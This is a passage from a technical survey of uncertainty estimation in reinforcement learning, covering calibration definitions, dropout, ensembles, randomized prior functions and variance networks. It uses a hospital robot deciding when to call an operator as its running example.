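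One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is very close to action advising. The decision maker either names an answer or replies "I don't know". The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ for "I don't know". They prove that a predictor is decision calibrated for all such tasks, with $\beta$ anywhere from 0 to 1, exactly when it meets the classification condition above (confidence equals accuracy at every level). If a request for help has a loss of 0.3, an agent with a confidence of 0.9 acts alone because it expects a loss of only 0.1. But if agents with that confidence are right only 60 per cent of the time, the average loss from acting alone is actually 0.4, which is more than the loss from asking.

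Besides making the forecast of the loss accurate, decision calibration ensures that the best rule according to the predictions does at least as well, on average, as any rule tailored to a different loss in the class. Confidence calibration alone is therefore enough to ensure that an agent that requests help when its confidence is below $1 - \beta$ does at least as well, on average, as it would with any other confidence threshold.

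This guarantee is limited because it assumes that the loss depends on the outcome and the decision but not directly on the input, so the same mistake is equally bad everywhere. For the robot, a wrong turn at the junction loses about 2 points per trip, while a wrong turn beside an open stairwell could lose far more. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time in both places should probably ask only at the stairwell, but confidence calibration gives it no basis for treating the two places differently. Zhao and colleagues say that tasks with an "I don't know" option are a tiny part of the decisions people care about. Calibration for every possible loss would cover the rest, but the data needed grow exponentially with the number of classes. They instead calibrate for decision makers with a limited number of options, which keeps the amount of data manageable.

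### Bellman calibration

There is a different definition for the value estimates themselves, with no stated uncertainty involved. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group states by predicted value and ask whether the average bootstrapped target in each group equals that value. They write the condition for state values and note that it carries over to action values if one treats each state-action pair as a state. For a policy $\pi$ that chooses the next action $A'$, an estimate $Q$ is *Bellman calibrated* if

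$$Q(S,A) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R + \gamma Q(S',A') \mid Q(S,A)\right].$$

The true action values are Bellman calibrated, because they satisfy the Bellman equation in every state. But a Bellman calibrated estimate can still be wrong. Suppose two actions end the task at once, one with an average reward of 2 and the other with 8, and the agent takes them equally often. An estimate of 5 for both is Bellman calibrated, since the average target is 5, but it is wrong by 3 for each action.

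The robot's lucky climbs show another limit. Its estimate for turning left matches the target exactly because the target is built from the same inflated estimate for the foot of the ramp. The error appears only at the foot of the ramp on fresh trips, where the average target is 4 and the estimate is 10. It would not show up in a test confined to junctions or in one that used the three trips the robot learned from.

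van der Laan and Kallus measure the remaining error as the root mean square, over states, of the average gap in each group. They then prove a bound for state values. With $\hat v$ as the estimate and $v_0$ as the true value function,

$$\|\hat v - v_0\| \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\left\{\text{Cal}(\hat v) + \min_\theta \|\theta(\hat v) - v_0\|\right\}.$$

$\text{Cal}(\hat v)$ is the Bellman calibration error. The second term is the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling $\theta$ of the predicted values, due to information missing from the estimate. In the example with rewards of 2 and 8, no relabelling helps because both actions have the same predicted value. The constant $C$ is 1 if following the policy leaves the mix of states unchanged, and larger if the policy moves towards states that are rare in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front is at least 100,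 so a small calibration error per step can accompany a large error in value. The condition is still useful because a tester can check it from single transitions, and van der Laan and Kallus build a recalibration method on it.

(Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, use "calibrated" for something else, namely learned values that are no lower than the true values of a reference policy.)

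### Calibration and discrimination

None of these definitions guarantees that an agent will ask for help when it should. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) separates calibration from discrimination. A prediction $F$ of an outcome $Y$ is calibrated on average if $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid F] = F$, and it does not discriminate at all if $F = \mathbb{E}[Y]$, the same number for every case. The second condition implies the first, which is why the forecaster who gave the same chance of rain every morning could be calibrated and still be no help.

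Suppose three agents each visit the same 1,000 states and make the same 100 errors. Agent A reports a 10% chance of error in every state. Agent B reports a 45% chance in 200 states that contain 90 of the errors, and a 1.25% chance in the other 800. Agent C ranks the states as B does but reports one-tenth of B's probability for each.

| Agent | Reported chance of error | Errors covered by a budget of 200 requests | Requests made with a threshold of 5 per cent |
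|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% in all states | about 20 | 1,000 |
| B | 45% in 200 states, 1.25% in 800 | 90 | 200 |
| C | 4.5% in 200 states, 0.125% in 800 | 90 | 0 |

If the agent simply spends a fixed budget on its most uncertain states, C does as well as B, and its overconfidence is harmless. With a fixed request threshold, C never asks. (Real agents often meet states one at a time and can't rank them in advance, which is why they need a threshold in the first place.)

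A single score can hide this. The Brier score, the mean squared error of a predicted probability, splits into two parts. In the notation of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, with $\eta(F)$ as the actual frequency of the event among cases with prediction $F$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(F - Y)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(F - \eta(F))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(F)(1 - \eta(F))\right].$$

The first part is calibration error. The second is small when the predictions sort the cases into groups with nearly certain outcomes. Agent A scores 0.090, all of it from the second part, and B scores 0.059. Agent C scores 0.092, slightly worse than A, even though using its ranking catches more than four times as many errors with the same budget. The area under the ROC curve is a common measure of ranking alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher reported risk than a randomly chosen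 non-error, with ties counting half. Its value is 0.5 for A and 0.89 for both B and C.

The same problem arises for variances. Levi and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts the same variance, equal to its overall mean squared error, has an ENCE of zero. They therefore also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary. This detects a constant prediction, but it can't distinguish informative variation from random variation.

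A model can even be accurate on average while its predictions of single steps are useless. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) study agents that plan with a learned model of state transitions. They prove that a calibrated model gives the right value for a policy, averaged over the states that the policy visits. They also note that a model can be calibrated by giving every transition the same average probability, which makes it useless for planning. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate value in the particular state where an agent decides whether to request help.

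### Comparing two actions

The robot at the junction has to know which of two values is higher, and the uncertainty of each value separately doesn't settle that. The variance of the gap is

$$\text{Var}(Q_1 - Q_2) = \text{Var}(Q_1) + \text{Var}(Q_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Q_1, Q_2).$$

Suppose the robot's beliefs about the values of the two routes are normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 2, and the mean for the right-hand route is higher by 1. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of 2.83, and the right-hand route is better with a probability of about 64 per cent. But if most of the uncertainty is about the queue at the loading bay, which delays the robot equally on either route, the errors are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 0.63 and the probability rises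 to about 94 per cent. A call to the operator is then much less useful, even though each value on its own is as uncertain as before.

The errors in two action values can also be negatively correlated. If a parcel is in one of two rooms, whatever raises the value of searching one lowers the value of searching the other. Treating the errors as independent then understates the uncertainty about which action is better, and the agent may skip a request for help that it should have made.

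Joint uncertainty also matters when an agent repeats a single action. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) compare two beliefs about a coin. Under the first, each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of heads. Under the second, there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give the next toss a 1/3 chance of tails, but the chance of ten tails in a row is $1/3^{10}$ under the first and 1/3 under the second. Checking one toss at a time can't distinguish the two beliefs, for the same reason that a single verdict per X-ray wasn't enough.

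Wen and colleagues then give an agent $K$ actions to choose from. All but one give a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal chance. The remaining action gives the same reward every time, but the agent doesn't know whether that reward is 1 or 0. The predicted reward is one half for every action, and each prediction is perfect. The right plan is to try the remaining action once and keep choosing it if the reward is 1. It is also the only action worth asking about. An agent that knows only the separate predictions can't identify this action and needs a number of tries proportional to $K$ to find the best policy. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves more generally that predictions that are optimal one outcome at a time can lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

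For an agent that cares about risk as well as averages, the comparison is between two return distributions. Prasad measures the part of their difference that a shift in the average can't explain:

$$\Delta = W_1(Z_1, Z_2) - |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, which for returns is the average gap between matching quantiles. At the junction, the ramp's worst 20 per cent of trips return 23.58 less than the corridor and its other 80 per cent return 3.42 more, so $W_1 = 0.2 \times 23.58 + 0.8 \times 3.42 = 7.45$. Subtracting the difference between the averages, 1.98, gives $\Delta = 5.47$. If one route were at least as good as the other at every quantile, $\Delta$ would be zero and there would be no risk to trade off.

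This quantity is hard to test because sampling noise alone makes it positive. Prasad's second audit used 200 runs per action and a fixed cut-off. It appeared to confirm two thirds of the agents' claimed trade-offs, but those results were all noise. Prasad then increased the number of runs to 2,000 and compared each result with the difference between two halves of the runs from a single action, which can only be due to chance. Almost none of the trade-offs that the agents had learned in three simplified Atari games passed this test.

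## How dropout, ensembles and variance networks estimate uncertainty

A deep Q-network outputs one number per action, with no estimate of spread to test for calibration. Three methods are usually used to add one. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off, an ensemble compares several separately trained networks, and a variance network has a second output for the variance. All three have further problems when the training targets come from the network's own predictions, so we assume for now that the targets are fixed, like the complete returns of the robot's past trips.

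### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout started out as a way to prevent overfitting. During training, each unit switches off at random with probability $\rho$, the dropout rate, and the others have to fit the target without it. After training, all the units normally stay on. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving the random switching on. For an input $x$, one draws $T$ random masks, runs the network once with each, and gets outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$. Their average $\mu$ is the prediction, and the stated variance is

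$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t^2 - \mu^2 + \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

The spread among the passes represents epistemic uncertainty, and the constant $1/\tau$ represents noise in the targets. This constant is the same for every input and is calculated from the settings rather than measured: $\tau = (1-\rho)\,l^2/(2N\lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda$ is the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and $l$ expresses a prior belief about how smooth the function is. The method adds little overhead because training doesn't change and the $T$ passes can run in parallel.

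The justification is Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution $p(\omega)$ over the network's weights $\omega$ and updates it on the data. The spread of predictions under the updated distribution, the posterior, is then the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so *variational inference* picks a simpler family of distributions $q(\omega)$ and searches it for the one closest to the posterior, by minimising

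$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \int q(\omega) \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\, d\omega + \text{KL}\left(q(\omega) \,\|\, p(\omega)\right).$$

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani define $q$ by taking fixed weight matrices and setting random columns to zero, as dropout does. They replace the integral with a single random mask per example and approximate the last term. This leaves the ordinary training loss with dropout and weight decay, so on their account, training a network with dropout is already approximate Bayesian inference.

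Under this argument, training looks for the distribution in the family closest to the true posterior, but even that one may be a poor approximation. Gal and Ghahramani's own test on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide gives some reason for caution. Far beyond the last measurement, ordinary dropout and Monte Carlo dropout both predicted senseless values, but ordinary dropout did so with full confidence, while Monte Carlo dropout put a wide band around its prediction, as it should. When they used the same data with a different type of unit, whose output levels off for large inputs, the band was so narrow that they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

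### Seeing a state once or a thousand times

Osband and colleagues prove that, awkwardly for this method, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises the average loss over examples and masks, plus a penalty on the weights. Duplicating every example doesn't change the average, so the same weights still minimise the total. The masks come from coin flips with a fixed rate $\rho$ that doesn't depend on the data, so the spread stays the same too.

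So one copy of the data and a thousand copies give the same stated uncertainty. Osband and colleagues work this out for a very simple network that estimates a single average by adding up $d$ units. Whatever the data, the standard deviation of its output is

$$\sigma = \mu \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{d(1-\rho)}}.$$

With 10 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, $\sigma$ is always about 32 per cent of the estimate. Suppose the robot uses this network for the left-hand route. After three lucky climbs, an estimate of 8 comes with a standard deviation of 2.5, although an average of three returns has a typical error of 6.2. After 1,000 trips, an estimate of 2.6 comes with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the typical error is now 0.34. The robot is overconfident when it knows least and underconfident when it knows most. (The formula also implies that an action value near zero has almost no uncertainty, however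 little data there is. Adding a constant to every return would change the robot's confidence.)

An agent may keep making the same mistake if its dropout spread doesn't respond to experience. Suppose an agent has two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often, and each turn it draws one dropout mask and plays whichever machine then looks better. Each mask has a fixed chance of switching off all the units behind the better machine's estimate, so the agent keeps making mistakes at a constant rate and its total loss grows linearly with the number of turns. With a reasonable approximation to the posterior, the loss grows only logarithmically. An agent that asks for advice when its spread exceeds a threshold has a similar problem, because an unresponsive spread may start below the threshold, so that the agent never asks, or stay above it, so that the agent never stops asking.

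Osband and colleagues call their lemma somewhat contrived. They keep the weight penalty fixed as the dataset grows, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation divides it by $N$. With that division, duplicating the data halves the penalty and shifts the weights a little. I don't think this fixes the method, because the penalty shrinks toward zero as data accumulate while the dropout rate stays the same, and in the simple network above the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\mu$ doesn't depend on the penalty at all.

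### Letting the dropout rate fall

The dropout rate can instead be lowered as data come in. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) train a separate rate for each layer. They agree that a fixed rate is a defect, because a network can then reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, and a network with tiny weights can't fit the data.

The rate needs a training signal of its own, since simply minimising prediction error would drive it to zero. The variational objective supplies one. For a layer with weight matrix $M$ and $K$ inputs, the divergence from the prior is, up to constants,

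$$\frac{l^2(1-\rho)}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,\mathcal{H}(\rho), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\rho)$ is largest at $\rho = 0.5$, so this term pulls the rate towards one half, more strongly in wide layers. The objective divides the whole expression by $N$, so the pull weakens as the dataset grows, and fitting the data pushes the rate down.

One technical obstacle remains. A mask of zeros and ones jumps instead of changing smoothly, so it has no useful gradient with respect to $\rho$. Concrete Dropout replaces each coin flip with a number between 0 and 1 that usually lands very near one end:

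$$\tilde z = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

Here $u$ is a uniform random number and $t$ is a small constant such as 0.1. When $\tilde z$ is near 1, the unit is off.

In a test on a noisy straight line, the learned rates started near 0.5 with 10 data points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell with them. Gal and colleagues also tried the method on an agent that balances a pendulum on a cart. It matched the reward of an earlier agent with a fixed rate of 0.1, and its uncertainty shrank from episode to episode. (The uncertainty there concerned a learned model of the cart's motion, not action values.)

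Concrete Dropout also avoids a compute-heavy search for a good dropout rate and adds almost no computation. Its gains elsewhere were modest, with an average rank on test likelihood among four methods of 2.44 across nine regression datasets, compared with 2.56 for dropout with a hand-tuned rate. Gal and colleagues still had to choose $l$ by hand for each dataset, and in these regression tests optimisation was slow and could settle on bad solutions unless the assumed noise started high. Osband and colleagues add that nothing guarantees how quickly or how closely the result approaches exact Bayesian inference.

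A more basic limit for an agent is that each layer has one dropout rate, which changes with the total amount of data. A state visited once in a million steps gets the same low rate as one visited a thousand times, so any difference in the spread of their predictions has to come from the weights.

### Ensembles

An ensemble replaces the random masks with separately trained networks. In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, $M$ networks with the same architecture start from different random weights and go through the same data in different random orders. For action values, the agent uses the average as its estimate and the disagreement as its uncertainty:

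$$\bar Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} Q_m(s,a), \qquad u^2(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(Q_m(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

The recommended default is an ensemble of $M = 5$ networks, which takes five times the parameters and training of a single network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that running the members in parallel reduces waiting time but not computation.

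Five members are also a small sample. If their predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, $u$ would fall below 38 per cent of the true standard deviation about one time in twenty. An agent that compares $u$ with a request threshold in hundreds of states will therefore skip some requests by chance alone.

This kind of disagreement reflects only what differs between training runs. All the members train on the same data, so $u$ doesn't measure how much the answer would change with other data. Statisticians address this by resampling, which means drawing $N$ examples from the dataset at random with replacement for each member, so that some appear several times and others not at all. On average, a resampled set contains about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, because each example's chance of being left out is $(1-1/N)^N \approx 1/e$. Training on fewer distinct examples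 hurts performance, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much uncertainty an ensemble misses when all its members train on the same data. They trained a whole ensemble on each of many randomly reweighted copies of a dataset, and split the resulting uncertainty into a part due to random seeds and a part due to the data. Their weights kept every example in use, whereas ordinary resampling leaves each copy with only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. The data part was 11 per cent as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, 30 per cent on the much larger ImageNet, 37 per cent on news articles and 66 per cent on a set of 900 images of skin lesions. An ordinary ensemble tracked the seed part closely. Jain and Bates take this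 to explain why ensembles work, since the seed part makes up most of the uncertainty.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, found that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout understated how much predictions varied in a simulated test. They drew 20 datasets from an artificial curve, trained 10 networks on each, and measured the variation in the predictions. With 100 data points per dataset, the variance was 0.041. The estimates were 0.007 from an ordinary ensemble, 0.006 from a resampled one and 0.009 from Monte Carlo dropout. In standard deviations, each method understated the variation by a factor of two or more. The ensemble figures differed a lot between runs, so the ratios are rough.

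Dataset size helps reconcile the two results. In Jain and Bates's work, the missing part was largest for the smallest dataset, and Jiménez and colleagues worked with very little data. An agent also has little data early in training, when advice is most useful.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. That fits dropout and ensembles, but not every method in their table. With 100 data points, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximate the posterior more directly, produced variances more than 50 times too large.

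### What makes members usefully different

Different starting weights don't guarantee different predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of networks that process graph data, such as road maps. The members of each ensemble ended up with different weights but computed nearly the same function. Their predictions stayed similar even when the test data shifted away from the training data and the errors grew, which is when an ensemble should show more uncertainty.

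*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) compared four ways of training an ensemble on patients' histories and measured how similar the members' internal representations were. Resampling the data made the members differ more than dropout or a penalty for agreement did. This goes against the earlier finding by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues that resampling hurts, but they judged ensembles by the quality of their predictions, not by how much the members disagreed.

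Ensemble members need to agree in states where there are data and disagree where there are none. Neither random seeds nor resampling ensures that they disagree where data are missing. More disagreement isn't always better, because members that disagreed equally in every state would lead the agent to ask for help in all of them.

### Agreement where there are no data

Osband and colleagues show the failure with eleven data points, evenly spaced from $-1$ to $1$. The target is 0 at the first ten and 5 at the last. The members of an ordinary ensemble of small networks fit all the points exactly and almost never disagree, even far outside the data. A resampled ensemble does better on the right, because about 35 per cent of the resampled sets omit the last point, so some members predict a rise and others don't. Resampling doesn't help on the left, because every target there is 0 in every resampled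 set, and the members keep predicting roughly 0 however far one moves from the data.

Suppose the hospital robot has so far wandered around level corridors without reaching the bay or getting stuck, and wandering earns a reward of 0. Every return is then 0, and resampling the returns yields only zeros, so all the ensemble members learn to output 0. No training example covers the top of the stairwell, and the simplest extrapolation is 0 there as well. The members therefore barely disagree, and the robot drives on without calling the operator.

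This happens because the loss is computed only on the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* notes that neither dropout nor ensembles compare the current input with the training inputs when they measure disagreement. Disagreement indicates an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to extrapolate differently.

### Randomized prior functions

Osband and colleagues make the ensemble members extrapolate differently by giving each one a second network with fixed random weights, called its prior function. The procedure for $K$ members is as follows.

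1. Give member $k$ a trainable network $f_{\theta_k}$ with random starting weights.
2. Make a noisy copy of the data for it, by resampling or by adding random noise to the targets.
3. Draw a random prior function $p_k$ and freeze it.
4. Train $\theta_k$ so that the sum $f_{\theta_k} + p_k$ fits the noisy data.
5. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

The trainable part of each member learns to cancel its prior function only where there are data. The members therefore agree there, but elsewhere their predictions still vary with their random prior functions. At the top of the stairwell, one member might predict 6 and another $-9$, and this disagreement gives the robot a reason to call for help.

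For linear models with normally distributed noise, this is more than a heuristic. Suppose $f_\theta(x) = x^\top\theta$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean $\bar\theta$ and variance $v$ in each direction. Draw $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each target to get $\tilde y_i$, and compute

$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_\theta \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top(\tilde\theta + \theta)\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{v}\|\theta\|^2\right\}.$$

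The result is an exact random draw from the Bayesian posterior.

A single action with $n$ recorded returns shows why. Take a prior mean of 0 and write $c = \sigma^2/v$. Solving the minimisation gives each member the estimate

$$\frac{c\,\tilde\theta + \sum_i \tilde y_i}{n + c}.$$

Across ensemble members, $\tilde\theta$ has variance $v$ and each $\tilde y_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$, so the estimate has variance $(c^2 v + n\sigma^2)/(n+c)^2 = \sigma^2/(n+c)$, which is the posterior variance. The ensemble's spread therefore shrinks at the correct rate as data accumulate, unlike dropout's. For the left-hand route, where $\sigma$ is 10.8, a prior standard deviation of 10 gives a spread of 10 before the first trip, 5.3 after three trips and 0.34 after 1,000.

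The robot cannot infer from three returns of 8 that $\sigma$ is 10.8, so somebody has to supply that value. If the robot resamples its returns instead of adding noise, every copy is 8, 8, 8, and the members differ only because of the prior. With the same $c$, their spread is then 2.8 instead of 5.3, which is overconfident but still enough to trigger a call at a threshold of 1.

With neural networks the guarantee no longer holds, and someone has to choose the scale of the prior functions. In a task where an agent must swing up a pole and receives a small penalty for moving, a small scale led the agent to stand still permanently, while a large scale made the priors' influence take longer to fade. At a suitable scale, the ensemble with priors learned the task, and none of the other methods tested ever earned a positive reward. These exploration results show that the ensemble's spread was large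 enough to send the agent to unfamiliar places, but not that it was the right size.

### A cheaper way to get many members

*Epistemic Neural Networks* describes all these methods in one format. The network takes an input $x$ and a random index $z$, and outputs $f_\theta(x,z)$. Variation in the output across values of $z$ represents uncertainty that more data could resolve. For dropout, the index is the mask. For an ensemble, it is the member's number, drawn uniformly from 1 to $K$. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses this formulation of ensembles for reinforcement learning agents.

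Holding $z$ fixed across actions preserves any correlation between the errors in their values, which matters when an agent compares two actions. If one ensemble member gives two routes values of 8 and 7 and another gives them 4 and 3, the gap is 1 in both cases, so the choice between them isn't in doubt.

The format also allows designs that aren't ensembles. The *epinet* is a small network added on top of a large one:

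$$f_\theta(x,z) = \mu_\zeta(x) + \sigma_\eta(\phi_\zeta(x), z) + \sigma^P(\phi_\zeta(x), z)$$

The large network $\mu_\zeta$ makes the basic prediction and supplies features $\phi_\zeta(x)$, typically from its last hidden layer. The small network $\sigma_\eta$ is trained, while $\sigma^P$ is a random prior function that stays fixed. Sampling many values of $z$ takes only one pass through the large network, which makes it practical to use many "members". On ImageNet, an epinet with fewer parameters than two ensemble members made better joint predictions about several images than an ensemble of 100, though its accuracy on single images barely changed. This was a classification test, so it doesn't show how well an epinet works for action values.

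### Variance networks

A variance network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input. Training treats the target $y$ as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and minimises the negative log-likelihood:

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

A small variance makes the first term small but magnifies any error in the second. For a given $x$, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero shows where the balance lies. With $f(x)$ as the true mean of the targets,

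$$\sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - \mu(x))^2\right] = \text{Var}(y \mid x) + \left(f(x) - \mu(x)\right)^2.$$

A variance network learns how large its errors typically are on the training data, and those errors come mostly from noise in the targets. It needs one extra output per action and produces its uncertainty estimate in a single forward pass.

The predicted variance has little to do with how much the robot knows. After 10,000 trips, its variance network correctly predicts a standard deviation of 10.8 for the left-hand route, although one more call to the operator would teach the robot nothing. After three lucky climbs, the targets are 8, 8 and 8. The network can fit these perfectly, and the loss then keeps falling as $\sigma^2$ shrinks. Only a floor on the variance stops this, such as the $10^{-6}$ that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add for numerical stability, which would leave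 the robot with a standard deviation of 0.001. In a state the robot has never visited, no training example constrains the variance, so the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas and train an ensemble of variance networks. The total variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mu_m(x) - \bar\mu(x)\right)^2.$$

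The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard interpretation, in which the first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. On a dataset of songs and their release years, the learned variances produced well-calibrated intervals. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used only the disagreement among five ordinary networks, the 80 per cent intervals contained just 20 per cent of the outcomes. This is not a fair test of epistemic uncertainty, because each release year is a single noisy outcome.

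The standard reading can also fail in the other direction, by mistaking model error for noise. Part of the artificial curve that Jiménez and colleagues used oscillates rapidly, with almost no noise. Their networks all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so the epistemic term was small and the shared error appeared in the variance outputs as if it were noise. An agent that bases its requests on the epistemic term would not ask for help in states with this kind of error. If it used the total uncertainty instead, it would ask in those states, but it would also keep asking in every state that is merely random.

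The table summarises the methods for fixed training targets. "Too small" means that the agent is likely to skip requests it should have made.

| Method | What its spread measures | Cost compared with one network | Typical error as a measure of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, fixed rate | How much the output depends on individual units | $T$ passes per prediction | Too small after a few visits, too large after many |
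| Concrete Dropout | The same, with a rate that falls as the whole dataset grows | $T$ passes per prediction, with no separate search for the rate | Can be too small in rare states once the dataset is large |
| Ensemble, same data | Differences due to random seeds | $M$ times the training and memory | Too small, above all far from the data or where members share an error |
| Ensemble, resampled data | Differences due to seeds and to the choice of data | $M$ times, with fewer distinct examples per member | Too small, and close to zero where all targets are equal |
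| Ensemble with prior functions | The same, plus prior ignorance where data are missing | $M$ times, plus the frozen networks | Depends on the prior scale: too small if it is low, too large for a while if it is high |
| Epinet | Variation with a random index, including a prior function | Less than two ensemble members | Depends on the design and scale of the prior |
| Variance network | Noise in the targets plus the squared error of the fit | One extra output per action | Too large in familiar noisy states, often too small in new ones |

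## What tests on classification show about calibration

An image classifier is much easier to test than an action value. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) notes that every sample in supervised learning has a true value to compare with the output. In a standard test, the images are also independent of one another and come from the same source as the training images. With a thousand answers given at 80 per cent confidence, a tester can measure their accuracy with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Much of the evidence about dropout and ensembles therefore comes from classification.

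### Recent comparisons of dropout and ensembles

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, 2026) trained a standard image network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per method. They tested it on ordinary images, heavily corrupted versions, and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The table gives the expected calibration error for the first two tests. For the house numbers, it gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the method ranks a house number as more uncertain than a CIFAR-10 image.

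| Method | Calibration error, ordinary images | Calibration error, corrupted images | Ranking of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.888 |

The ensemble did best in every column, but its calibration error was about 30 times larger on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. It classified 57.5 per cent of the corrupted images correctly, with an average confidence close to 78 per cent if nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence. Dropout improved calibration but was no better than a single network at picking out the house numbers, so on that task it would not have helped an agent that used a fixed number of help requests on its most uncertain cases.

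BatchEnsemble uses less memory and computation than an ordinary ensemble because its members share one set of weights, which each member rescales slightly. Its members' predictions hardly differed, even on the house numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, a 2025 study of matching database records, reports a similar problem. Its ensemble members differed only in the starting weights of their last layer, and calibration error fell on some datasets but did not change significantly on others. An agent that saves memory by attaching several value outputs to one shared network risks the same problem.

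Ensembles don't always give better uncertainty estimates than dropout. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compared the two methods on noisy recordings of heart murmurs. For one type of network, the ensemble had the lower calibration error (0.314 against 0.328), and for the other, dropout did (0.210 against 0.222). The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of method, and all four figures are poor. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found a much larger gap between the methods in a regression task. The intervals from a ten-member ensemble contained less than half the share of outcomes they should have, while dropout with learned rates achieved full coverage with a tenth as much training. The task had only two input variables, though, and a more complex one might have made the ensemble members disagree more. In *Localising Dropout Variance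 in Twin Networks* (2025), which estimates the effects of treatments, ensemble disagreement tracked errors better when the test data differed strongly from the training data, and dropout did better when the ensemble members had converged on similar predictions.

### Good calibration with no warning far from the data

All of these tests compare confidence with observed labels. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, instead generated artificial data, so they knew the true probability of each class at every point. The inputs were points on a plane, and most lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre. They trained six methods on 250 to 10,000 points.

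All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test data. Grefsrud and colleagues then tested points 80 to 120 units and 700 to 1,000 units from the centre. The ensemble and dropout gave almost no uncertainty at either distance. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that compares each new input with the training data, became more uncertain. The overall calibration scores barely reflected this problem because few test points lay even in the outer tails of the data.

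They also explain why calibration can conflict with caution when data are scarce. Suppose a method estimates a success rate by the observed frequency. This estimate is right on average over all the datasets that could have occurred, but after a single success it is 100 per cent, with a variance of zero. The same happens to the robot after three lucky climbs. If the robot instead starts with a flat prior over all possible success rates, its estimate after three successes in three climbs is

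$$\frac{3+1}{3+2} = 0.8,$$

with a standard deviation of 0.16. (That this equals the true rate is a coincidence.) The prior biases the estimate towards one half, which makes it slightly wrong on average but much less likely to be confidently wrong.

### Temperature scaling

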